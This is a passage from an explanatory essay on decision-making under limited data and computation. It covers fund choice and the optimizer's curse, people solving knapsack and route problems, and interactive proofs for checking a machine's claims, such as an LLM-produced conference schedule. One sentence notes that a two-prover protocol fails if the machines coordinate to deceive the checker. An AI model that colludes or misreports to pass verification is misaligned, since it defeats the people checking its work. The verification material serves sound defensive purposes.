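That is about 500 years. Even then, the saver has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because the observed average is as likely to fall below 0.1 as above it. Raising the chance to 80% takes more than 1,000 years.

The difference is worth having. Over 30 years, an extra 0.1 points a month leaves the saver with about 43% more money.

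Random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as much data. A gap of 1 point a month would take about five years to detect, and a gap of 0.01 points would take about 51,000 years. The same rule applies to any comparison based on noisy trials, whether of funds, medicines or web pages.

Checking prices more often doesn't help the saver estimate the average difference. A month has about 21 trading days, so the average daily difference is 1/21 of the monthly one, while the daily standard deviation is smaller only by a factor of √21. The saver then needs 21 times as many observations, which still takes 500 years. Frequent data do improve estimates of variances, because every day adds evidence about how much prices fluctuate. This is one reason ignoring average returns worked so well in the tests.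 According to *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026), a central finding of earlier research is that errors in average returns do far more damage than errors in covariances, which combine variances and correlations.

More computing power would not help the saver either, because ten years of returns do not determine which fund is better. The team with the Korean tour could close its gap with 44 processor-years of computing because the walking times already determined the answer.

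The saver can still do better than tossing a coin by picking the fund that is ahead after ten years. If the monthly differences between the funds are independent and follow a bell curve, fund A has about a 61% chance of being ahead by then, so this method picks the wrong fund about four times in ten.

### Why the best-looking fund disappoints

Choosing the fund with the highest estimated return also leads people to expect too much from it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated, even when no individual estimate is biased.

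Suppose two funds will each return 5% a year, and an analyst's forecast for each is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. Each forecast is right on average. If the errors are independent, at least one forecast is 7% in three cases out of four, and both are 3% in the remaining case. A saver who always picks the fund with the higher forecast therefore expects an average return of ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 3 = 6% but gets 5%. If both forecasts always erred in the same direction, the saver would expect 5% on average, which matches the actual return.

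The general proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, is short:

1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, or the decision maker would have chosen differently.
2. The chosen option's true value is at most that of the truly best option.
3. So the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own.
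4. The error in the best option's estimate averages zero, so the error in the chosen option's estimate averages zero or more.

The more options there are, the more the highest estimate tends to overstate that option's value. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, the average is 1.54.

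The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. The table below, from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), covers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. A simulation error had made the disappointment look much smaller in the original paper, which gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1. Gaps and disappointments are in standard deviations of the estimates.

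| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If ten equally good funds have monthly returns that vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, then after ten years the typical error in each fund's average is 4/√120, or about 0.37 points. The top fund's recorded average will exceed its true average by about 1.54 × 0.37 = 0.56 points a month, or nearly 7 points a year. A portfolio optimizer is especially vulnerable to this error because it puts the most money into funds whose records look better than their true averages.

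Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each noisy estimate with a prior estimate, using Bayes' rule. If the saver believes that funds' true averages typically differ from their common mean by 0.1 points a month, the saver should keep only about 7% of the lead a fund shows in a ten-year record, which reduces a lead of 0.56 points to 0.04. If the prior is right, the adjusted estimates are no longer too high on average.

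Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker has to get the prior from somewhere. One alternative is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that can still reach it despite the largest error in its estimate, relative to the typical error. Suppose fund X has an estimated return of 8% with a typical error of 4 points, fund Y has 6% with a typical error of 1 point, and the saver needs 4%. X still reaches 4% if its estimate is one typical error too high, and Y does if its estimate is two too high, so the saver should take Y. A saver who needs 7% should take X, because Y's estimate is already below that. This is satisficing to protect against bad estimates rather than to save thinking time. It still requires an estimate of the typical error, which for a young fund may be as doubtful as the estimated return.

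### Small worlds and simple rules

Leonard Savage's decision theory requires an agent to list every possible state of the world and every consequence before choosing. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he compared this approach to the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasted it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage thought the approach was reasonable only in a *small world*, a situation simple enough for such a list. He considered even planning a picnic or playing chess too complicated.

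The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer builds on this distinction. In a small world, such as a casino, an agent can calculate the best choice. In a large world, where some possibilities or probabilities are unknown, Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can do better than optimization and don't just save effort. He calls a rule *ecologically rational* if it suits the environment in which someone uses it. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* quotes his favourite example, a story from his book *Risk Savvy*. In the story, Markowitz invests his own retirement savings in an equal split instead of using the method that won him a Nobel Prize.

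The story proves little, but a good statistical argument supports it. A forecast can be wrong because its assumptions are wrong, which statisticians call bias, or because it follows chance patterns in a particular sample, which they call variance. Suppose again that the true averages of funds typically differ from their common mean by 0.1 points a month. Treating all the funds as equal then gives an average squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. Using each fund's own ten-year record gives 4²/120 = 0.133, which is 13 times as large. The records give the smaller error only after 1,600 months, or about 133 years.

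A Bayesian who combines both sources correctly does only slightly better, with a squared error of about 0.0093, and must know that the funds differ by about 0.1 points to do so. An agent who guesses 0.5 points would give the records far too much weight and do worse than one who ignored them. I think this is the strongest part of Gigerenzer's case.

Theorists have also found conditions under which the equal split is exactly or nearly the best:

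- The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1967 that it is best for a risk-averse saver whose information about all the funds is the same. With two funds, a 70/30 split is then exactly as attractive as a 30/70 split. Mixing those two plans gives 50/50, and someone who dislikes risk likes the mixture at least as much as either.
- Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, show that equal weights have the lowest variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. Shifting money from one asset to another then cannot reduce the risk. They tested this on combined forecasts of US share returns, not on savings portfolios, and found that it held roughly for forecasts one month ahead but less well over longer periods.
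- Yuan and Zhou prove that the equal split approaches the best Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out.
- *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that the safest portfolio against wrong assumptions approaches an equal split as the investor's doubts about the model grow without limit.

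Samuelson's result matters most for a bounded agent. A saver who has no useful evidence about how the funds differ can use it to prove that an equal split is the best choice given what they know, even though one fund is almost certainly better than the others.

The premise fails as soon as the saver knows something that distinguishes the funds. In the example with standard deviations of 20 and 10, the equal split has a variance of 125, while the lowest possible is 80. Fees distinguish funds even more clearly. If two funds hold the same shares and one charges 0.1 points a month more, the cheaper fund does better every month. The saver can know this without 500 years of returns, just as Stigler could rule out macaroni without experiments.

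The result of an equal split also depends on which funds are on offer. The rule puts 80% into shares if a pension plan offers four share funds and one bond fund, but only 20% if it offers one share fund and four bond funds. Whoever chooses the funds on offer therefore makes the most important decision, which is how much to put into shares.

Gigerenzer's distinction between small and large worlds doesn't fully explain the test results, however. DeMiguel and colleagues also simulated 2,000 years of returns that followed one fixed bell curve, which is about as close to a small world as investing gets. With 25 or 50 assets and realistic levels of risk, Markowitz's method still did worse than the equal split, even with 6,000 months (500 years) of data. Optimization can therefore fail for lack of data even when the model is correct. The problem is worse in real markets because companies, laws and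 technologies change, and returns from 500 years ago would describe a different economy.

### In defence of optimization

The best-known reply came from Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington in 2010. They built more than 50,000 portfolios and concluded that the forecasts were the problem, not optimization. An investor who extrapolates the last few years may forecast that cash will beat shares because it recently did. Kritzman, Page and Turkington instead estimated each asset's return from a long period before the test began or from all the data available at the time, or they ignored average returns. Their optimized portfolios usually beat the equal split.

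*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2025) restates the argument on the website of State Street, the financial company where Turkington heads a research group. It attributes the earlier results to "naïve five-year return extrapolations" and says that preferring the equal split implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless.

They are right that an optimizer needs sensible inputs, and that nobody has to use a five-year average as a forecast. But they describe the other side too harshly. The main tests by DeMiguel and colleagues used ten years of data, and some of the models tested already ignored average returns. The result implies that those models lost more from errors in the information than they gained from using it, not that information is worthless.

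*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) argues that an investor with even modest forecasting ability gains substantially from Markowitz's approach, after trading costs. But investors have to know whether they have that ability. A small amount of skill produces a small difference in returns, so the length of track record needed to confirm it follows the same inverse-square law.

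Optimization has done somewhat better in more recent tests. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original experiment with data up to 2023, charging 0.5% on all trades. Again, no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset and every measure. But strategies beat it on the Sharpe ratio by a statistically significant margin 19 times, compared with 5 in the original. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the change mainly to more volatile markets.

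Those 19 wins came from 72 comparisons, each with a 10% chance of a false positive. If every strategy had only matched the equal split, luck would have produced about seven wins. So some of the 19 are probably real, but the test cannot show which ones.

Using all the data accumulated so far, instead of only the latest ten years, raised the number of wins to 24. On the industry data, the plain Markowitz method's Sharpe ratio rose from 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for the equal split. This supports Kritzman and colleagues' view that short samples caused much of the poor performance. Few savers could copy the Markowitz portfolio, though, because its monthly trades averaged 34 times the money invested.

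*Measuring the risk or reducing it, that is the question* (2026) reports that, in a test on Japan's Nikkei index, the equal split had a small positive average return, while three portfolios designed to minimize risk had negative ones. The test favoured the equal split because the other portfolios relied on only 20 past observations and did not aim for high returns.

Yuan and Zhou found that mixing the equal split with an estimated portfolio beats the equal split alone when there are few assets relative to the amount of data. With many assets, they had to add strategies based on known pricing anomalies or machine learning to beat it, and they warn that these strategies are not guaranteed to stay profitable. A saver who picks the strategy with the best results in these tests is again choosing the highest of many noisy estimates, and should expect the strategy to do worse in future than it did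 in the tests.

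## Untrained people packing a knapsack

Unlike a saver, who lacks data about the funds, someone packing a knapsack can see the weight and value of every item. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) tested how well people choose when they have all the facts and the problem is small. Twenty volunteers each tried eight packing problems twice, for a total of 320 attempts. Each problem had 10 or 12 items, so a computer could instantly list every possible selection (at most 4,096).

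Participants clicked on items to add or remove them, and the screen showed the running total of weight and value. They had up to four minutes per attempt and pressed the space bar when they believed they had found the best packing. They earned $0 to $4 per attempt, depending on the value they packed, plus $5 for showing up.

Participants found the best packing in 37.4% of attempts, but their packings were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a bag filled at random. They tried only about 14 different selections on average, while a typical problem had 1,381 ways to fill the bag. Random search would have found the best packing about 10% of the time, so they were not searching at random.

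A packing can have nearly the maximum value and still contain the wrong items. If item A in the three-item bag had been worth 47 instead of 30, a person who packed only A would have reached 98% of the maximum value without packing any of the right items. In the experiment, the value of a selection was only weakly related to how many items differed between it and the best one. Participants came closest to the maximum value on the problems where they found the best packing least often, although eight problems are too few to show that this holds generally.

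### What makes a problem hard for people

The success rate ranged from 2.7% on the hardest problem to 74.4% on the easiest. Murawski and Bossaerts predicted it with a measure of difficulty called *Sahni-k*, named after an algorithm that tries every possible group of k items as a start and fills the rest of the bag by value per kilogram. A problem's difficulty is the smallest k for which the algorithm finds the best packing. The three-item bag has k = 1 because the plain value-per-kilogram rule fails, but starting with B leads to C. Success fell as k rose, as it had in an earlier study of 124 people with the same problems.

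People seem to work in a similar way. They tended to start with the items worth the most per kilogram and then look for improvements, but they rarely removed an item they had packed early, so the first full bag strongly influenced the final one. People who swapped several items at once did better on problems with a high k.

The participants also tried very different selections. The average participant visited 3.6% of the allowed selections, while all 20 together visited 42.1%. For each problem, at least one participant found the best packing. By pooling their answers and comparing totals, they could have identified it, but they would not have had a proof that it was the best.

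Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, asked whether hardness can be measured without assuming any particular way of solving a problem. They compared three kinds of yes-or-no question:

- Can a route link 20 cities without exceeding a given length? (85% correct)
- Can all the bulbs in a puzzle be lit at once, if each has three switches and some bulbs share switches? (87% correct)
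- Can a selection from six items reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit? (83% correct, from an earlier experiment)

If the limit on a route is generous, the answer is nearly always "yes", and if it is very tight, nearly always "no". Computers typically need the most time in between, where about half of randomly generated problems have a solution. People made more mistakes on these in-between problems in all three tasks. In the route and bulb tasks, where they could choose how long to work, they also spent longer on them, but not enough to make up for the difficulty.

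Another measure is the gap between the target and the best achievable result. In the knapsack task, Franco and colleagues divide this gap by the total value of all the items. The items in the three-item bag are worth 78 in total, and the best packing is worth 48. When the question is whether any packing reaches 70, the gap is 22/78, or 0.28. With a target of 49, it is 1/78, or 0.01. Smaller gaps led to more mistakes. The gap accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy among route problems and 47% among knapsack problems, but only 17% among bulb puzzles, where the design made the gap's effect hard to isolate.

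To confirm that a packing worth 48 is the best, a person has to ask whether any packing is worth slightly more, and people are most often wrong on questions with such small gaps.

Franco and colleagues also suggest that people rule out groups of options without trying each one. Their evidence is that the gap affected performance even when no option would have worked and the correct answer was "no". But a simpler explanation is that people judge by how close their best attempt comes to the limit, without ruling anything out. Someone whose best route so far is much too long can safely answer "no", while someone whose best route barely misses the limit may suspect that a better one exists.

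### Did they know when they had found it?

Nobody measured this directly. Murawski and Bossaerts report no ratings of confidence, so they had to infer what participants knew from what they did.

Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that participants who found the best packing mostly did not realize they had found it. Their main evidence is that 31.2% of those who found it on the first attempt failed to find it on the second. This is weak support, because some people may have known the answer and forgotten it, and the 68.8% who succeeded again may have repeated the same search without knowing that the result was optimal.

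Participants nearly always pressed the space bar before time ran out, but about six in ten of the packings they submitted were not the best. If they pressed it because they believed they had found the best packing, they were usually mistaken. But they may have pressed it because they thought their packing was good enough, since they were paid according to how close they came to the maximum value. The average packing fell 2.6% short of that maximum, which would cost a participant about 10 cents if pay was strictly proportional to value.

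Participants also kept searching long after the average gain from another step had dropped to zero. Murawski and Bossaerts see this as violating the economic principle that people stop when more effort no longer helps. They reject the explanation that participants were holding out for an unrealistically high value, because they would then have used all the available time.

Another possible explanation is that participants were checking whether their packing was the best. Someone who has found the best packing without knowing it can reasonably look for a better one, and will gain nothing. But most participants had not found the best packing, so a good check would often have led to an improvement. The lack of gains suggests that any checking they did was poor.

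Few participants can have had good grounds for certainty that an answer was optimal, because they had tried about 1% of the possible full bags and it is difficult to work out a tight bound for a dozen items in one's head. In *Not so smart?*, a later drug trial with the same eight problems, the researchers did not tell participants whether an answer was optimal.

### Recognizing the shortest route by eye

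People do better at finding short routes, at least when they can see the places as dots on a flat map. *Global perceptual processing in problem solving* (Ormerod and Chronicle, 1999) describes a 1996 experiment in which people drew tours of 10 and 20 points that were less than 1% longer than the estimated shortest. Three simple computer methods produced tours that were 2.1% to 7.3% too long. The layouts were unusually regular, which may have helped. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (UC Irvine, 2025) reports that people's tours of up to 120 points are within 10% of the shortest. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reports that the time people take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points.

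This is consistent with the travelling salesman problem being hard, because the people drew good tours without proving that they were the shortest. UC Irvine describes a proposal that people group nearby points, solve each group and join the results. In 52% of trials, a person's tour exactly followed the groups they had marked separately.

Feedback on length helps people improve a tour, but the benefit is limited. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let 28 people redraw tours as often as they liked and told them the length each time. Participants tended to keep links that belonged to the shortest tour and replace others, but they became worse at telling the two apart with more attempts. Acuña and Parada suggest that participants ran out of ideas. Running out of ideas does not show that a tour is optimal, just as a program does not show this by stopping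 when it finds no improving swap.

Ormerod and Chronicle showed people tours of 10 points and asked whether each was the shortest possible. In their final experiment, people were almost always right about tours that were optimal or about 45% too long. On tours about 15% too long, they did no better than chance. Suppose someone accepts every optimal tour and half of those that are 15% too long. If they see equal numbers of each, only two-thirds of their "yes" answers will be correct.

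Comparing tours is also hard. Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem*, asked 120 people to pick the shortest of four computer-made tours of the same 30 to 70 points. They chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When a statistical model using only the enclosed area, the number of crossings and the variation in link lengths labelled a tour the shortest, it was right 96% of the time. The information needed to choose well was therefore visible in the tours, but the participants were unpaid online volunteers and may not have tried very hard.

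A crossing is the most useful of these clues, because it proves that a tour on a flat map is not the shortest. Suppose the links AC and BD cross at X. Going straight from A to B is shorter than going via X, and so is going from C to D, so

AB + CD < (AX + XB) + (CX + XD) = AC + BD

Replacing the crossed links with AB and CD therefore saves distance. So does replacing them with AD and BC, and one of the two replacements always leaves a single tour. But a tour without crossings can still be much longer than the shortest one.

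People can also misuse this clue. MacGregor (2017), in *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, showed people pairs of tours whose lengths differed by less than 2%. Participants judged the tour with a crossing to be longer 66% of the time, although it was slightly shorter in nearly every case. A crossing means that some shorter tour exists, but not necessarily that the other tour in the pair is shorter.

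A tour's attractiveness is also a rough guide to its length. In *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures* (Vickers, Lee and colleagues, 2006), people rated the attractiveness of 162 tours of 25 points, and shorter tours got higher ratings on average. In an earlier study by Vickers and others, one group drew the most attractive path they could and another drew the shortest. Several people in different groups drew the same path, although a few in the first group preferred symmetrical paths that were much longer. Vickers and colleagues suggest that a sense of beauty, like a feeling of confidence, may help people judge the results of automatic perception.

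The ratings cannot show that people recognize an optimum, because the top category included every tour up to 5% longer than the shortest known tour. The averages may also hide large differences between people. In the published version, Vickers and colleagues warn against relying only on group results.

MacGregor thinks that people are unlikely to know without outside help that they have found the shortest tour, except in trivial cases. Sarah Carruthers concluded in 2015 that if people cannot tell when they have reached a goal, they must be pursuing a different one, such as drawing a valid tour. MacGregor adds that the goal could be a valid tour with no crossings. That would be a form of satisficing, with a standard that people can check by eye.

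### Choosing as if one had optimized

Many economic models assume that people choose the best available option. Economists know that people don't solve equations when they shop, but often argue that people need only behave *as if* they did. Milton Friedman's 1953 example is an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of the balls' paths. On this view, economists should judge a model by its predictions, and the mental process behind a choice doesn't matter.

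The knapsack results partly support this defence. A model that assumed optimal packing would have overestimated the average value by less than 3%, which is good enough for many purposes. But it would have predicted the wrong selection in more than 60% of cases. That could badly mislead an economist who wants to know which products people buy, and not only how satisfied they will be.

Murawski and Bossaerts object that the defence assumes *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent. They argue that if finding the best option is intractable, a person's preferences are in effect incomplete. This seems to misidentify the problem. Participants could compare any two packings by reading the totals on the screen, but they couldn't reliably find the best of several thousand.

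A stronger objection is that hardness results apply to every process, conscious or not. If P and NP differ, no fast process can find the best packing in every case, so the difficulty remains even if people only act as if they optimized. But a computer can easily solve a 12-item knapsack, and the objection does not rule out people coming close to the best packing, since fast methods can guarantee 99% of the maximum value on any knapsack problem.

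The review *Uncertainty and computational complexity* points out that whether computational hardness affects human choices is an empirical question, because nobody has a formal account of how the brain computes. The experiments suggest that it does, but they cover only a few kinds of problem. Theory can help identify where the "as if" defence is most plausible. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* cites a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that choosing from many separate menus becomes tractable if the value of each choice does not depend on the others. A person can then make each choice separately. The shared weight limit in a knapsack problem prevents this.

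For some decisions, even coming close to the best choice is intractable. The same paper considers an agent who knows how a signal is produced and must choose an action after seeing it. For example, an investor may know how a company's accounts, reporting choices and audit lead to its published results, but still find it very hard to work out what those results imply about the company. Assuming that P differs from PP, a class that contains NP, no efficient method always finds the action with the highest expected payoff, unless one action is best whatever the truth is.

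Suppose the investor can buy or decline, and the right choice pays 10 while the wrong one pays 5. Always declining guarantees at least half of the best possible expected payoff. If P and NP differ, no efficient method without randomness can guarantee more than half after every signal, even when only two signals are possible. If the number of possible signals is limited, an investor who accepts a small chance of failure can do better by simulating the process many times and choosing the action that did best.

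## An organiser checking a conference schedule that a machine produced

The people packing knapsacks had to find an answer and judge it alone. Someone who gets an answer from a machine can also question the machine, and the right questions can reveal much more than inspecting the answer does. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the example of a conference organiser who receives a schedule from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The LLM says the schedule has no conflicts. For that to be true, the records must show each speaker and each room as free at the scheduled times, and no session may need a person or a room that another session is using at the same moment.

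The organiser can turn the claim that the schedule has no conflicts into a list of requirements. Ten sessions give 10 requirements about availability. They also form 45 pairs, and each pair must avoid both a room clash and a speaker clash, which adds 90 more. A single failure refutes the claim, so if Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser only has to look at those two entries. To confirm the claim, they have to check all 100 requirements.

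Suppose the organiser instead draws requirements at random, with repeats allowed. If exactly one of the 100 fails, each draw has a 1% chance of finding it, so n draws miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 82% after 20 draws, 37% after 100 and about 5% after 300. Avoiding repeats helps, but the organiser must still check 95 requirements to get the chance of a miss down to 5%, and checking all 100 would miss nothing.

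Random checks are much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 10 of the 100 requirements fail, 29 random draws will find at least one failure more than 95% of the time, and 29 draws would also be enough for a list of a million requirements with 100,000 failures. A small sample can therefore show that failures are rare, but not that there are none. This makes sampling a poor way to verify optimality, since a single better option disproves the claim and may be one among billions.

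The modest guarantee from sampling holds only if the organiser writes the list, fixes the schedule before drawing the sample, and compares entries with the original records instead of the machine's account of them. Even then, if the records wrongly list Lee as free all day, the schedule can pass every check and still include a session Lee can't attend.

### Spreading an error so that few checks find it

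In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test for matrix products that detects a single wrong entry about as easily as a thousand. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a machine returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50.

The checker picks a random pair r, each of whose numbers is 0 or 1, and multiplies B by r, then A by the result. If C is the product of A and B, multiplying C by r directly must give the same answer. There are four possible pairs:

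| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

A round can miss a wrong product up to half the time, but no more often. Suppose the entry in row j and column k is wrong. If every number in r except the k-th is held fixed, changing the k-th from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers in row j by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero both before and after, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error. Ten rounds with fresh random numbers therefore miss a wrong product with probability at most 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

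The advantage is clearest with large matrices. With 1,000 rows, ten rounds take about 10 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the textbook method. A checker who used the same 10 million multiplications to recompute randomly chosen entries could check 10,000 of the million entries. If just one entry were wrong, the checker would find it 1% of the time.

Freivalds' test works because one can combine the entries of the true product without computing them. The organiser can't do the same with the results of 100 requirements, because they would first have to work out all 100. But the machine can do that work for them, and there are ways to detect wrong results.

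### From "no conflicts" to "no better schedule"

The organiser may also want to know whether another schedule would be better, for example by using fewer time slots. Suppose there are three sessions and each pair shares a speaker. The machine puts them in three slots and claims that two would not be enough. That claim covers all eight possible two-slot schedules. With 50 sessions, there would be more than a million billion. There is a quick method for deciding whether a set of sessions fits into two slots, but deciding whether it fits into three is NP-complete.

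A certificate that no such schedule exists can be far too long for the organiser. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) notes that the largest certificates of this kind at recent solver competitions approach a terabyte. An *interactive proof* replaces the certificate with a conversation. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A powerful *prover* makes a claim, and a weak checker, whom theorists call the verifier, asks it questions that depend on random choices. The exchange must have two properties:

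- *Completeness:* if the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules can convince the checker.
- *Soundness:* if the claim is false, no prover can convince the checker, whatever it answers, except with a small probability.

The *sum-check protocol* is the main tool for building such proofs. *State of the Art Report* (2023) credits it to Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. To use it, we first turn the claim into arithmetic. Let x, y and z be the slots of the three sessions, with 0 for the morning and 1 for the afternoon. The expression x + y − 2xy equals 1 if x and y differ and 0 if they are the same. The product

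g(x, y, z) = (x + y − 2xy)(y + z − 2yz)(x + z − 2xz)

is therefore 1 for a schedule without conflicts and 0 for any other. Adding up g over the eight schedules counts the ones that work, and the machine claims that this sum is 0.

The organiser could add up eight terms, but the protocol also works when there are far too many. It uses g at values other than 0 and 1, which do not correspond to any schedule:

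1. The machine adds up g over y and z and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 2x − 2x². The organiser confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total of 0.
2. The organiser picks a random value for x, say 3. The formula gives −12, so the machine now has to show that g(3, y, z), added up over y and z, comes to −12.
3. The machine sends this sum as a formula in y, (3 − 5y)(5y − 2). Its values at 0 and 1 are −6 and −6, which add up to −12. The organiser picks y = 2, and the formula gives −56.
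4. The machine sends the formula for z, −7(2 − 3z)(3 − 5z). Its values at 0 and 1 are −42 and −14, which add up to −56. The organiser picks z = 4, and the formula gives −1,190.
5. The organiser computes g(3, 2, 4) without help. It is (−7)(−10)(−17) = −1,190, so the organiser accepts.

If some two-slot schedule did work, the correct first formula would add up to more than 0, so the machine would have to send a different one to pass the first step. Neither formula contains a power higher than x², so the two agree for at most two values of x. Unless the organiser happens to pick one of those values, the machine has to defend another false total in the next round. If the organiser never picks such a value in any round, the organiser's own calculation at the end will show that the machine's claim was false.

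A false claim about three sessions therefore goes undetected with probability at most 3 × 2 divided by the number of values the organiser can pick from. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves a general bound of the number of variables times the degree, divided by the number of possible values. Real protocols keep only remainders after division by a large prime, so the number of possible values equals that prime. If the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, a common choice, the probability is less than 3 in a billion billion.

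As in Freivalds' test, an error in one place on the original list shows up almost everywhere in the test. With 50 sessions, the sum has over a million billion terms, but the exchange takes only 50 rounds.

### What the machine has to do

Adi Shamir extended these methods to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Such a computer can also work out the prover's best replies by backward induction over all possible exchanges, as in a game of limited length, so a conversation with one prover cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE. The class of problems with these interactive proofs, called IP, is therefore exactly PSPACE.

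Because PSPACE contains all of NP and coNP, the theorem IP = PSPACE implies that a checker with little time can verify that a tour is the shortest, even if most shortest tours have no short certificate. The checker must accept a tiny chance of error and have a strong enough prover to question. The same is true for packings, schedules, and chess on large boards if the rules limit the length of games.

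The drawback is how much work the prover must do. The scheduling machine had to add up g over every combination of the remaining choices, so its work doubled with each extra session. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) points out that exponential work is unavoidable in general unless P equals PSPACE. But it attributes the lack of practical use to a more fixable problem, which is that the provers in the textbook proofs list all possibilities, although real solvers have much better methods.

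The tool blic is a working solver that also acts as the prover. In tests on logic problems, answering the checker's questions took about 2.8 times as long as finding the answer, and the chance of accepting a false answer was at most about 1 in 800 million. For the largest version of a domino-placing game, blic took 25 seconds to solve the problem and prove its answer, and the checker took one second. A rival solver that writes ordinary certificates needed 80 minutes, and its certificate took about 90 minutes to check. The comparison somewhat favours blic because the rival is written in Python, a slow language. The solving method behind blic also performs poorly on problems with many variables.

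Most solvers for yes-or-no logic problems use other methods, and with those, proving an answer still takes the machine far longer than finding it. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, tested a protocol on 2,890 formulas with no solution. On the larger ones, the checker was about 1,000 times faster than a program that reads the whole certificate, but the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver. The formulas were small by competition standards, mostly with at most a few hundred variables, and the solver was old.

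The protocol also needs two provers that cannot communicate. The checker uses each one's answers to test the other's, instead of having them debate, so the method fails if they can coordinate. Czerner and colleagues admit that a checker cannot verify that the provers are independent, so the method protects against faulty software but not against deliberate deception by a machine. Their program also skips one of the protocol's two tests and assumes that the certificate has the right format.

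### Checking a computation that someone else ran

Often the machine has run a long but feasible computation, and the person who receives the result wants to check that the computation ran correctly without repeating it. This doesn't require the full power of PSPACE. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol for this, known as GKR.

GKR arranges the computation in layers of simple operations, each using results from the layer before. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that a wrong value in one layer implies a wrong value somewhere in the layer that feeds it. The checker uses sum-check to turn a claim about the output into a claim about the previous layer, and repeats this layer by layer back to the input, which they can inspect directly. Their work grows with the size of the input and the number of layers, but only with the logarithm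 of the number of operations. The prover's work is polynomial in the number of operations. The method therefore saves the checker a lot of work when the computation has few, wide layers, but little when it is a single long chain of steps.

Much scientific software works with rounded numbers, so the checker has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest prover could hide a large error by splitting it into many small ones. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts GKR so that it accepts results within one distance of the exact answer and almost always rejects those beyond a larger distance. The paper does not report any tests of a working system.

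For exact computations, proofs of this kind became practical in 2025. Most working systems need no back-and-forth between prover and checker. The prover derives the checker's "random" picks by applying a cryptographic function to its own messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later. The guarantee then holds only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest of these systems rely on the sum-check protocol.

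The most demanding use is Ethereum, a public ledger whose participants currently re-run every block of transactions to check it. *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* (neuder, 2026) describes a plan for them to check a short proof instead. In December the Ethereum Foundation (2025) reported that the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and that the best systems could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the intended hardware. The company Axiom reports an average of 2.4 seconds with 16 graphics processors.

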